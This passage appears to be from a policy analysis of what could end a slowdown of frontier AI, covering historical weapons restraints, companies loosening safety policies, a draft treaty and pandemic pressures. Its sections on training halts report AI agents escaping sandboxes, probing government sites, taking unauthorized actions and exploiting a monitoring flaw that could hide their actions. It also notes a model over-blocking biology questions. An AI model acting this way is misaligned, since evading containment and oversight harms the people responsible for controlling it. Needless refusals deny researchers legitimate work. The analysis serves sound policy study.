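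Withdrawal let Finland start planning to bring mines back, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, but did not itself put any in the ground. Finland and Lithuania intended to begin producing mines in 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Reuters. Human Rights Watch argued that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily, and MAG asked the departing countries to keep following the treaty's norms. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty.

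### Poison gas in Europe

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war but not its production or stockpiling, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with it. In practice, the protocol was a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise in the 1930s in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China, which could not retaliate with it either.

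Apart from isolated incidents, no army used gas on Europe's battlefields between 1939 and 1945. The restraint applied only to combat, and Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps.

Each side had moments of extreme need. In the summer of 1940, British commanders expecting a German invasion planned to use gas against troops landing on the beaches. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked the military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, and he reluctantly agreed. By 1945 Germany had roughly 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have, but it did not use the gas even as it faced total defeat.

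Historians usually start with Germany's fear of retaliation. Churchill and President Roosevelt both threatened publicly to answer gas with gas, and by 1944 Allied bombers could reach almost any German city. The fear rested partly on a mistake. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a German chemical executive, told Hitler that other countries probably knew about nerve agents and could soon outproduce Germany, but the Allies had no nerve agents.

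Others point to poor readiness. Frederic Brown argued in *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968) that armed forces had never absorbed gas into their ordinary training and planning. A commander considering gas would have lacked stocks in the right place, or protective equipment against retaliation. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

Gas also had limited military value. Its effect depends on the weather, and it works poorly against troops with good masks and contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross. An army advancing quickly has little use for it, and for much of the war the winning side was advancing quickly. In 1944 Churchill's planners doubted that gas would be decisive and expected it to complicate the Allied advance in France.

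In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. He concluded that the culture of each military organization explains the pattern better than the treaties do. Officers tended to respect limits on a weapon that did not fit their way of fighting. The explanations are hard to separate, because an army that dislikes gas prepares less for it and then has more to fear from retaliation. The protocol on its own plays little part in any of them.

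### Comparing the cases

This section uses these five cases because each restraint faced a serious need and is well documented, so the share that gave way can't be used to estimate how often restraints fail in general. Restraints that people kept without incident are missing. None of the five concerns a commercial general-purpose technology. Nuclear tests earned no revenue, and investors lost no money when submarine captains followed the rules. The cases can still show how a need leads to a breach, and they provide a limited check on the four tests. For these cases, the fourth test is whether meeting the need required whatever the restraint withheld.

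| Restraint | Was the need credible? | Who felt it? | Did it last? | Did it require what the restraint withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research pause | Yes, MERS was already spreading | Researchers and some critics of risky experiments | Yes | For some projects |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes, though Moscow had caused the crisis | The Soviet leadership | The Berlin crisis for months, the arms race for decades | Not for Berlin |
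| Submarine rules | Yes | US naval leaders | Nearly four years | Yes |
| Landmine ban | Yes, in the view of all five governments | Five of more than 150 members | Yes | Disputed |
| Gas ban in Europe | Yes | Each side at different times | Yes | Mostly not |

Credibility and duration do not distinguish the restraint that held from the others. Britain's need in 1940 and Germany's in 1945 were at least as grave as any the Soviet Union had over Berlin.

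Whether a need must be shared to end a restraint depends on the kind of restraint. One government's need ended the nuclear test moratorium for everybody, because once the Soviet Union tested, the United States would have lost part of its lead by continuing to hold back. When five governments left the landmine ban to meet their own needs, it stayed in place for the rest, since Finnish mines, for example, did not put Portugal at a disadvantage. A slowdown of frontier AI is much closer to the moratorium, because its participants are rivals, so one participant's need could be enough to end it.

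The fourth test fits submarines and gas well. Japan depended on merchant shipping, and the United States already had submarines that could sink it once captains were free to ignore the rules. Using gas offered little advantage and risked retaliation. But the test does not fit the moratorium, because the explosions of 1961 could not have improved the Soviet position in Berlin in time, though they were useful as a show of strength. A government could likewise order a large training run in a crisis to impress a rival, even if the new model would arrive too late to help.

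How fast each restraint gave way depended heavily on preparation. The American submarine order followed a year of planning, and the Soviet test followed months of work at the site, but Finland had to start planning for mines after it left the treaty. An order to build a test site or draft a war plan can therefore be an earlier warning than the emergency. For frontier AI, much of the preparation continues during the present kind of slowdown, because companies keep building data centers and doing research while they delay a training run.

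Fear of retaliation helped sustain the gas ban, but a slowdown of frontier AI lacks a comparable deterrent. A general who considered using gas knew who would retaliate and roughly how. The main danger of restarting AI development too soon is that developers could lose control of a model, and an official who doubts that danger won't be deterred by it. Rivals could provide some deterrence if they could detect a restart and quickly respond with their own, but that would also end the slowdown.

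Submarines, mines and gas also differ from a future AI model because they were weapons that already existed or were simple to make. A government could send out a submarine the same day it gave the order, but a new model takes months to train, which gives officials time to reconsider. The virus pause and the test moratorium are closer precedents because both restrained the development of something new. The virus pause had a written procedure for urgent cases, and it survived while half the projects went ahead. The test moratorium had no such procedure, so a government that wanted even one test had to abandon it.

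## How limits on AI have been loosened so far

Since the start of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union have each loosened a limit on AI, and none did so in response to an emergency. The companies cited competition, while the European Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the cost of compliance. Only Anthropic's change removed a promise to stop training.

### Four changes and the reasons for them

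In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise on February 4, 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the change in a blog post. "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership," they wrote, and they argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google still promises to respect international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch found it worrying that an industry leader would abandon its own red lines. Manyika and Hassabis named no particular war or threat, so a company could give the same reason for loosening its limits at any time while states are rivals.

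In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

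The reasoning behind this clause is sound for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal who can get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developers is an additional danger. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a promise to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In that first version, Anthropic said it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response", after consulting governments, if a rogue state, for example, were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. By late 2024, a lower threshold had replaced this condition, and Anthropic might relax its safeguards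 if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. It also thought a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would still delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

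Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that month over military uses of Claude, but the reasons it gave for the new policy were about other AI companies.

The European Union's change had a different cause. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" AI, including systems for hiring and credit scoring. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the duties.

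The European Commission said it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the standards companies needed in order to comply were late and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. It presented the delay as part of a wider package meant to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 120 civil society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery.

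The Commission's argument is partly reasonable, since companies cannot follow unfinished standards. But the standards had already been late for some time when the Commission refused a delay in July, so lateness alone does not explain why it had changed its mind by November. Pressure over Europe's competitiveness probably explains the change. The postponed duties apply to particular uses of AI, and the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not limit how capable those models may become. The postponement is therefore better evidence of how a regulator gives way than of how a slowdown of frontier AI would end.

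Economic pressure and rivalry were enough to loosen all four limits. Google's and Anthropic's reasons also apply mainly to a company acting alone. Anthropic's argument against pausing would be much weaker if every leading developer slowed down at once under rules that outsiders could check. A pandemic or a debt crisis could instead give all of them a reason to restart together.

### How OpenAI's training halts ended

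OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first halt to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after that because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. Many Astra workloads also had to wait until staff moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety research.

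The September halt was broader and shorter. After an agent in training reached the live internet through a gap in the network filters, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Before work could resume, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

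OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in nearly all the services that still had outside connections, such as logging and authentication, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the wider halt. Internet access stays off during frontier training until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient.

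The public learned of the restart on October 23. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also covered a separate review, in which METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Reuters does not mention the large run on hold since August, so the restart may not have included it.

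OpenAI did not say how much the halts cost in total. It said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That expense continues now that training has resumed. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

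Customers had little reason to demand a restart. Smaller training runs continued during the August hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, on September 29, in the middle of the second halt. Neither halt lasted long enough for people to miss a model they would otherwise have had, so the two are weak evidence about whether a longer slowdown would continue if an outside need arose.

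Anthropic's response shows how awkward it is for a company to stop alone. In August it said its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described both companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

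Half a year earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause on its own. It then did so anyway because its models had taken unauthorized actions on real systems. A written promise seems to have mattered less in 2026 than a frightening incident. Such an incident can prompt restraint, but it can also leave little to sustain that restraint once people think the danger has passed.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's outline

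On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to establish four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

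- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal

None of these layers limits how fast a company may train. A signatory could comply with all four while doubling its pace, so people facing an urgent need would not have to get around the accord to build a better model. The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

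Trump's adviser David Sacks defended the arrangement by saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", according to Basu. A few days earlier, after OpenAI's second halt, Trump had ruled out anything stronger, citing the rivalry with China. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there.

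The accord could still affect how a later slowdown ends. Auditors and directors who already receive reports on training runs would be well placed to notice if a company secretly restarted one. They would be less useful against an open decision to restart, because none of the four layers gives a director grounds to object to speed alone.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His outline for a law covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

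In an emergency, the speed limit would work differently from a ban, because the wait of 60 to 90 days would not itself prevent doctors or engineers from using a new model. If a pandemic began the day after training ended, a laboratory could use the new model to work on a vaccine during the wait. Officials would need an exemption only if they thought the *next* model was worth having up to three months sooner. Few emergencies would justify that, though a war with a country close behind in AI might.

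Amodei would stop development if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but his concern about authoritarian states is a reason to continue. Congress would have to decide how much evidence of a foreign lead would justify suspending the speed limit, and who should assess that evidence. Any company that wanted to move faster would have an obvious stake in those decisions.

### A draft treaty with room for medicine

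The most detailed proposal for a long halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that might last for decades. It would restrict research into better training methods and limit training by the number of calculations a run uses:

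| Calculations used to train a new model | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods, and only if American and Chinese inspectors both consent |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would have a stricter cap of 10²³ calculations.

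Most specialized AI would fit under the ceiling. One exception is ESM3, a protein-design model that the biology company EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024 using slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could authorize carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe, including runs above the upper limit. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out.

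This is close to the exemption that kept the American pause on virus research going, and it suits a pandemic well. Both governments would feel the need, and a protein model doesn't threaten either of them. It would be harder to apply if medical researchers said they needed a better general-purpose model, because the director-general could hardly call one safe under the treaty's premises.

The draft also lets the director-general change the training limits immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues probably have tighter limits in mind, since a discovery could suddenly make small training runs dangerous, but their wording also allows looser ones. In 30 days, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times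 the upper limit. The new model would still exist after the limit returned. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run first, which makes the procedure hard to abuse. A final treaty could prevent this loosening by allowing the director-general only to tighten the limits.

The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt mainly concern safety: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. Economic hardship and disease are not among them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry, but argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be much worse. A government that puts the risk far lower will find decades of waiting hard to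 accept, and the draft treaty offers it little except the carve-outs.

A country outside the treaty would face export controls on AI chips and possibly sanctions, and members could then disrupt a project they considered dangerous. Leaving would therefore have far worse consequences for most countries than leaving the landmine ban had for Finland. The threat is weaker against the United States and China, the two countries the treaty depends on. If they were close to war, each would refuse to approve the other's training runs, and neither could rely on the coalition to restrain its rival. Scher and colleagues foresee a version of this problem, writing that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

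## Pandemics and illness: outbreak frequencies and drug trials

Disease could create pressure to end a slowdown of frontier AI, either suddenly through a pandemic or constantly through cancer and other chronic illnesses. In both cases, the argument for ending the slowdown depends largely on whether medicine lacks good ideas, which a better model might supply, or lacks the means to test and manufacture the candidate treatments it already has.

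### How often pandemics come

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 comes about once in 59 years, a 1.7 percent chance each year. The paper uses records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and leaves out later ones because vaccines and modern drugs changed how epidemics end. It fits a curve to the intensity of these epidemics (deaths per year as a share of world population) and combines it with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019.

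The 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 64 years is much too narrow. It accounts for errors in the historical death counts but not for the possibility that the curve no longer holds. The estimate also uses COVID-19's officially reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year. WHO's later figure for excess deaths is three times as high, and on the same curve a pandemic of that intensity occurs about once in 120 years. The paper's summary gives a 38 percent chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, but that figure is for an outbreak with eight times the reported deaths.

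Simulations give higher figures. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for Global Development, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent. Madhav and colleagues kept that range in the later book version. They simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, in which influenza viruses and coronaviruses spread through a model of the world's population and travel.

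Their detailed results suggest that 2 to 3 percent is too low for COVID-19's true toll. In the simulations, a pandemic with that annual chance kills roughly 20 to 35 million people, while Madhav and colleagues think COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million in 2020 and 2021. The annual chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million is 4.2 percent. For roughly the same toll, then, the two methods differ about fivefold:

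| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical curve, WHO's excess deaths | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | 15% |
| Historical curve, reported deaths | 1.7% | 3.4% | 16% | 29% |
| Simulations, middle of the published range | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 40% |
| Simulations, at least 10 million deaths | 4.2% | 8.2% | 35% | 58% |

The simulations may underestimate the risk, because Madhav and colleagues left out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and because animal viruses seem to be infecting people more often. AI could add to the risk, and Amodei expects in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks from AI models may soon follow the cyber risks. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would probably strengthen support for a slowdown, as the Hugging Face attack did.

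Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4 percent of the simulated outbreaks but cause 68 percent of the deaths. In the earlier example of the waiting rule, a pandemic had to kill about 120 million extra people in a year before launching became the better choice. In the simulations, the chance of a pandemic with a total toll that large is slightly less than 0.5 percent a year. The simulations are least reliable for pandemics of this size because nobody knows how societies would behave.

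### What AI did against COVID-19

The best-known success is baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis made by Eli Lilly. In early 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for an approved drug that might keep the new coronavirus out of lung cells. They proposed baricitinib in *The Lancet* on February 4, weeks before most countries had an outbreak.

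Doctors then had to test whether baricitinib worked. An NIH trial found that adding it to the antiviral drug remdesivir shortened the typical recovery from eight days to seven, and US regulators authorized the combination in November 2020. Lilly's own trial, COV-BARRIER, compared baricitinib with a placebo in 1,525 hospital patients. The drug missed the trial's main goal of keeping patients from getting worse, but 8 percent of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with 13 percent on placebo. The British RECOVERY trial of 8,156 patients found a smaller benefit, with 12 percent dying on baricitinib and 14 percent without it. Nearly all the RECOVERY patients were already taking steroids.

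RECOVERY announced that result in March 2022, 25 months after BenevolentAI's proposal. The same trial had needed about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid identified without AI, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors had plenty of plausible drugs in 2020, but in most countries they lacked a trial as large and simple as RECOVERY, which enrolled patients across Britain's public hospitals.

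AI did much worse at diagnosis and prognosis. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues examined 232 models in one update of their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), and thought two were promising. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed AI for reading chest scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). Of 2,212 studies, they examined the 62 that met basic quality standards and found no model fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of children to represent patients without COVID-19, so their software could score well by telling children from adults. A good general model of 2026 might well catch that mistake, but it could not supply the missing scans of adults without COVID-19.

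### From a virus's genome to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the NIH settled on a vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, and the days in between went as follows:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 – January 13 | 2 | Choosing the genetic sequence |
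| First batch | January 13 – March 16 | 63 | Making and checking doses, permission to inject people |
| Early trials | March 16 – July 27 | 133 | Choosing a dose, measuring immune responses, preparing the large trial |
| Large trial and review | July 27 – December 18 | 144 | Recruiting 30,000 people, waiting for infections, two months of safety data |

Design took less than 1 percent of the 342 days. It was quick because researchers had already spent years on related viruses, including MERS, and knew how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. A more capable model in January 2020 could have saved at most two days.

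Most people still had to wait after COVID-19 vaccines were authorized. At the end of 2021, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose, because factories could not make enough and richer countries had bought most of the early supply.

CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the next vaccine to be ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days. This 100 Days Mission depends mostly on work done before an outbreak. Scientists would prepare and test prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses, hospitals would keep trial sites on standby, and regulators would agree on which immune responses count as evidence of protection. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated that such a system could have prevented more than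 eight million COVID-19 deaths.

Better AI could help with this plan by designing the prototypes, drafting trial protocols and applications to regulators, predicting where infections will rise so that trials recruit in the right towns, and finding out why a batch failed. Specialized AI and existing general models can already do much of that work. Even with better AI, the first volunteer would still take about six weeks to show the vaccine's full effect, because Moderna's two doses are 28 days apart and the immune response needs about two more weeks. Governments could save more time by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, as British researchers later did with unvaccinated ones, but that is an ethical decision that does not depend on better AI.

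This assessment would change for a virus that is harder to vaccinate against. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, and no vaccine is in use yet. If a fast-spreading virus were as resistant to vaccines as HIV, designing a vaccine could take years instead of days, and a model more capable in immunology than any existing one might be very valuable. Antiviral drugs are an intermediate case. Pfizer's chemists first made the main ingredient of Paxlovid in July 2020, starting from work on the SARS virus of 2003, and regulators authorized the drug 17 months later.

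### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drug design takes longer outside an emergency, but AI has already shortened it. Insilico Medicine (2026), which uses generative AI to find drugs, reports that it needs 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate fit for formal safety testing, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. Its most advanced drug is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's AI identified the protein that the drug targets and designed the molecule.

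The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on placebo. The difference is encouraging because approved drugs for the disease only slow the decline in lung function, but with only about 18 people in each group, a few unusual patients could shift an average that much.

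A phase 3 trial, in which Insilico plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, will settle the matter. The company announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, so that patient will finish in September 2027 at the earliest. Stopping all frontier training on the day the trial began would not have changed the date of the result.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to reaching patients. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation of molecules, with machine learning in a supporting role, though people often count it among AI's successes. Campbell's *EADV 2026* (2026) reported that in a phase 3 trial, 36.5 percent of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on a rival drug. American regulators are expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide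 on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

AI-designed drugs also fail. BenevolentAI's eczema drug did no better than placebo in a mid-stage trial in 2023. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* pointed out that investors put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, but no drug on the market was labelled "AI-discovered". Zasocitinib may soon change that, depending on how the label is defined. The spending is too recent to judge by approved drugs, since most of what it funded could not have finished trials by now.

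Scientists in general report a similar shift in the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science* (2026), surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25 percent a shrinking one. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

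### What officials would probably allow first

In a pandemic, scientists would first want better access to existing models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked most basic biology questions because it feared someone might use the model to develop weapons. For a time, the block made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Anthropic could lift such a block for approved vaccine laboratories within days. It could also give them access to a finished model it was withholding from general release. Both steps carry some risk of misuse, but neither would advance frontier capabilities.

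The next step would be to give medical researchers computing power, as the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium did. The White House, the Department of Energy and IBM set it up in March 2020 with other companies, universities and national laboratories. Scientists submitted short proposals, a panel of experts reviewed them, and the consortium matched the best with free time on a suitable machine. It began with about 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and grew to about 600, with 43 members and more than 100 projects.

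The consortium is a better model for organizing help quickly than for getting results. It opened six days after Moderna injected its first volunteer, so it played no part in creating the fastest vaccine. Today a single AI company could offer much more computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed delivers about 40,000 petaflops, though in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. Less than 2 percent of that cluster would match the consortium's nominal speed, so a company could help virologists without restarting a frontier training run.

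If researchers needed to train a new model, officials could exempt a specialized one, such as a model that predicts how a virus will mutate, much as the NIH exempted MERS research from the 2014–17 pause. The danger is that a company might describe a general-purpose training run as medical and a frightened government might accept the claim. Whoever drafts the rules should therefore decide before any pandemic what counts as a medical model and who may certify one.

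### The argument from delayed cures

Chronic disease kills more people every year than COVID-19 did. According to Transformer, cancer alone kills more than 188,000 people a week, or nearly 10 million a year. WHO's estimate for COVID-19 averages about 7.5 million deaths a year over 2020 and 2021.

Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) disputes the argument AI executives draw from such numbers, that if superintelligence would cure cancer, anybody who slows it down is letting people die. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* makes a more careful version of the argument. It suggests that someone who expects a cure by 2200 should see a good chance of one soon after AI can do the research that people do now.

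In the most influential forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagined millions of copies of an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to direct experiments as well as answer questions. He predicted that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes the predicted cures as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

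In June 2026, Emma Pierson, who teaches AI at Berkeley, replied in an Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Amodei had been her mentor before he co-founded Anthropic. Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. She would benefit from a cure as much as almost anyone, but she hopes for delays in building superhuman AI.

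She doubts more intelligence would cure cancer soon, because the data come from experiments and trials that cannot run at computer speed, and because researchers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. She also thinks AI will change much more than medicine and institutions are not ready for it. "I will wait a little longer for a cure," she wrote, even if it meant losing her fertility.

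Slow clinical trials are a weaker objection to Amodei than they seem. OpenAI puts the average length of trials at nearly 7.5 years, and Amodei puts the whole regulatory process at seven to eight. But if a cure requires a better model and then eight years of testing, a one-year slowdown would still delay the cure by one year. If the cure would have prevented 95 percent of cancer deaths, a possibility that Pierson attributes to Amodei, about nine million more people would die because of the delay.

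The objection is much stronger where testing capacity is already full, as the growing backlogs in Codreanu's survey suggest it often is. Another thousand promising molecules would only add to the backlog. A better model could still help if it predicted which drugs would succeed, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Doubling the success rate would double the number of cures from the same trials, and that seems the best reason to think that progress against chronic disease depends on frontier AI.

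Nobody knows whether a more capable general model could choose that well. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded because it could learn from a huge, clean collection of known structures, as Transformer explains. No such collection exists for cancer, and many of the measurements a model would need do not exist yet. Some, such as five-year survival, take years to collect.

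Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to overload the current system, and he wants regulators to prepare standards for replacing some animal tests with AI predictions, for simulated control groups, and for biological markers that show sooner whether a drug works. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues instead for more and faster early trials in people, according to Transformer. Governments could make either change during a slowdown, and both would speed up cures that existing AI has already helped to find. People who are persuaded by the argument about delayed cures should therefore want them, whatever they think about frontier training.

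Patients have changed medical rules before. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Within a few years, the agency was letting dying patients get drugs still under study and companies win early approval based on a biological marker, though it kept the general requirement for trials. Today's patients will find it harder to argue against an AI slowdown, because they cannot point to a particular drug that it keeps from them.

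### Verdict on the four tests

A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 could plausibly create a need to end a slowdown over ten or twenty years, but is unlikely to do so over a few weeks. Even if the chance of such a pandemic starting is 4.2 percent a year, the chance that one starts during Anthropic's six-week delay is about 0.5 percent.

A pandemic would affect countries unevenly. According to Madhav and colleagues, the United States had 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people in 2020 and 2021. China had slightly fewer deaths than normal, though many more people died there after it dropped its controls in late 2022. In the first two years of a similar pandemic, an American president might want to relax a treaty slowing frontier AI while the Chinese government saw no reason to.

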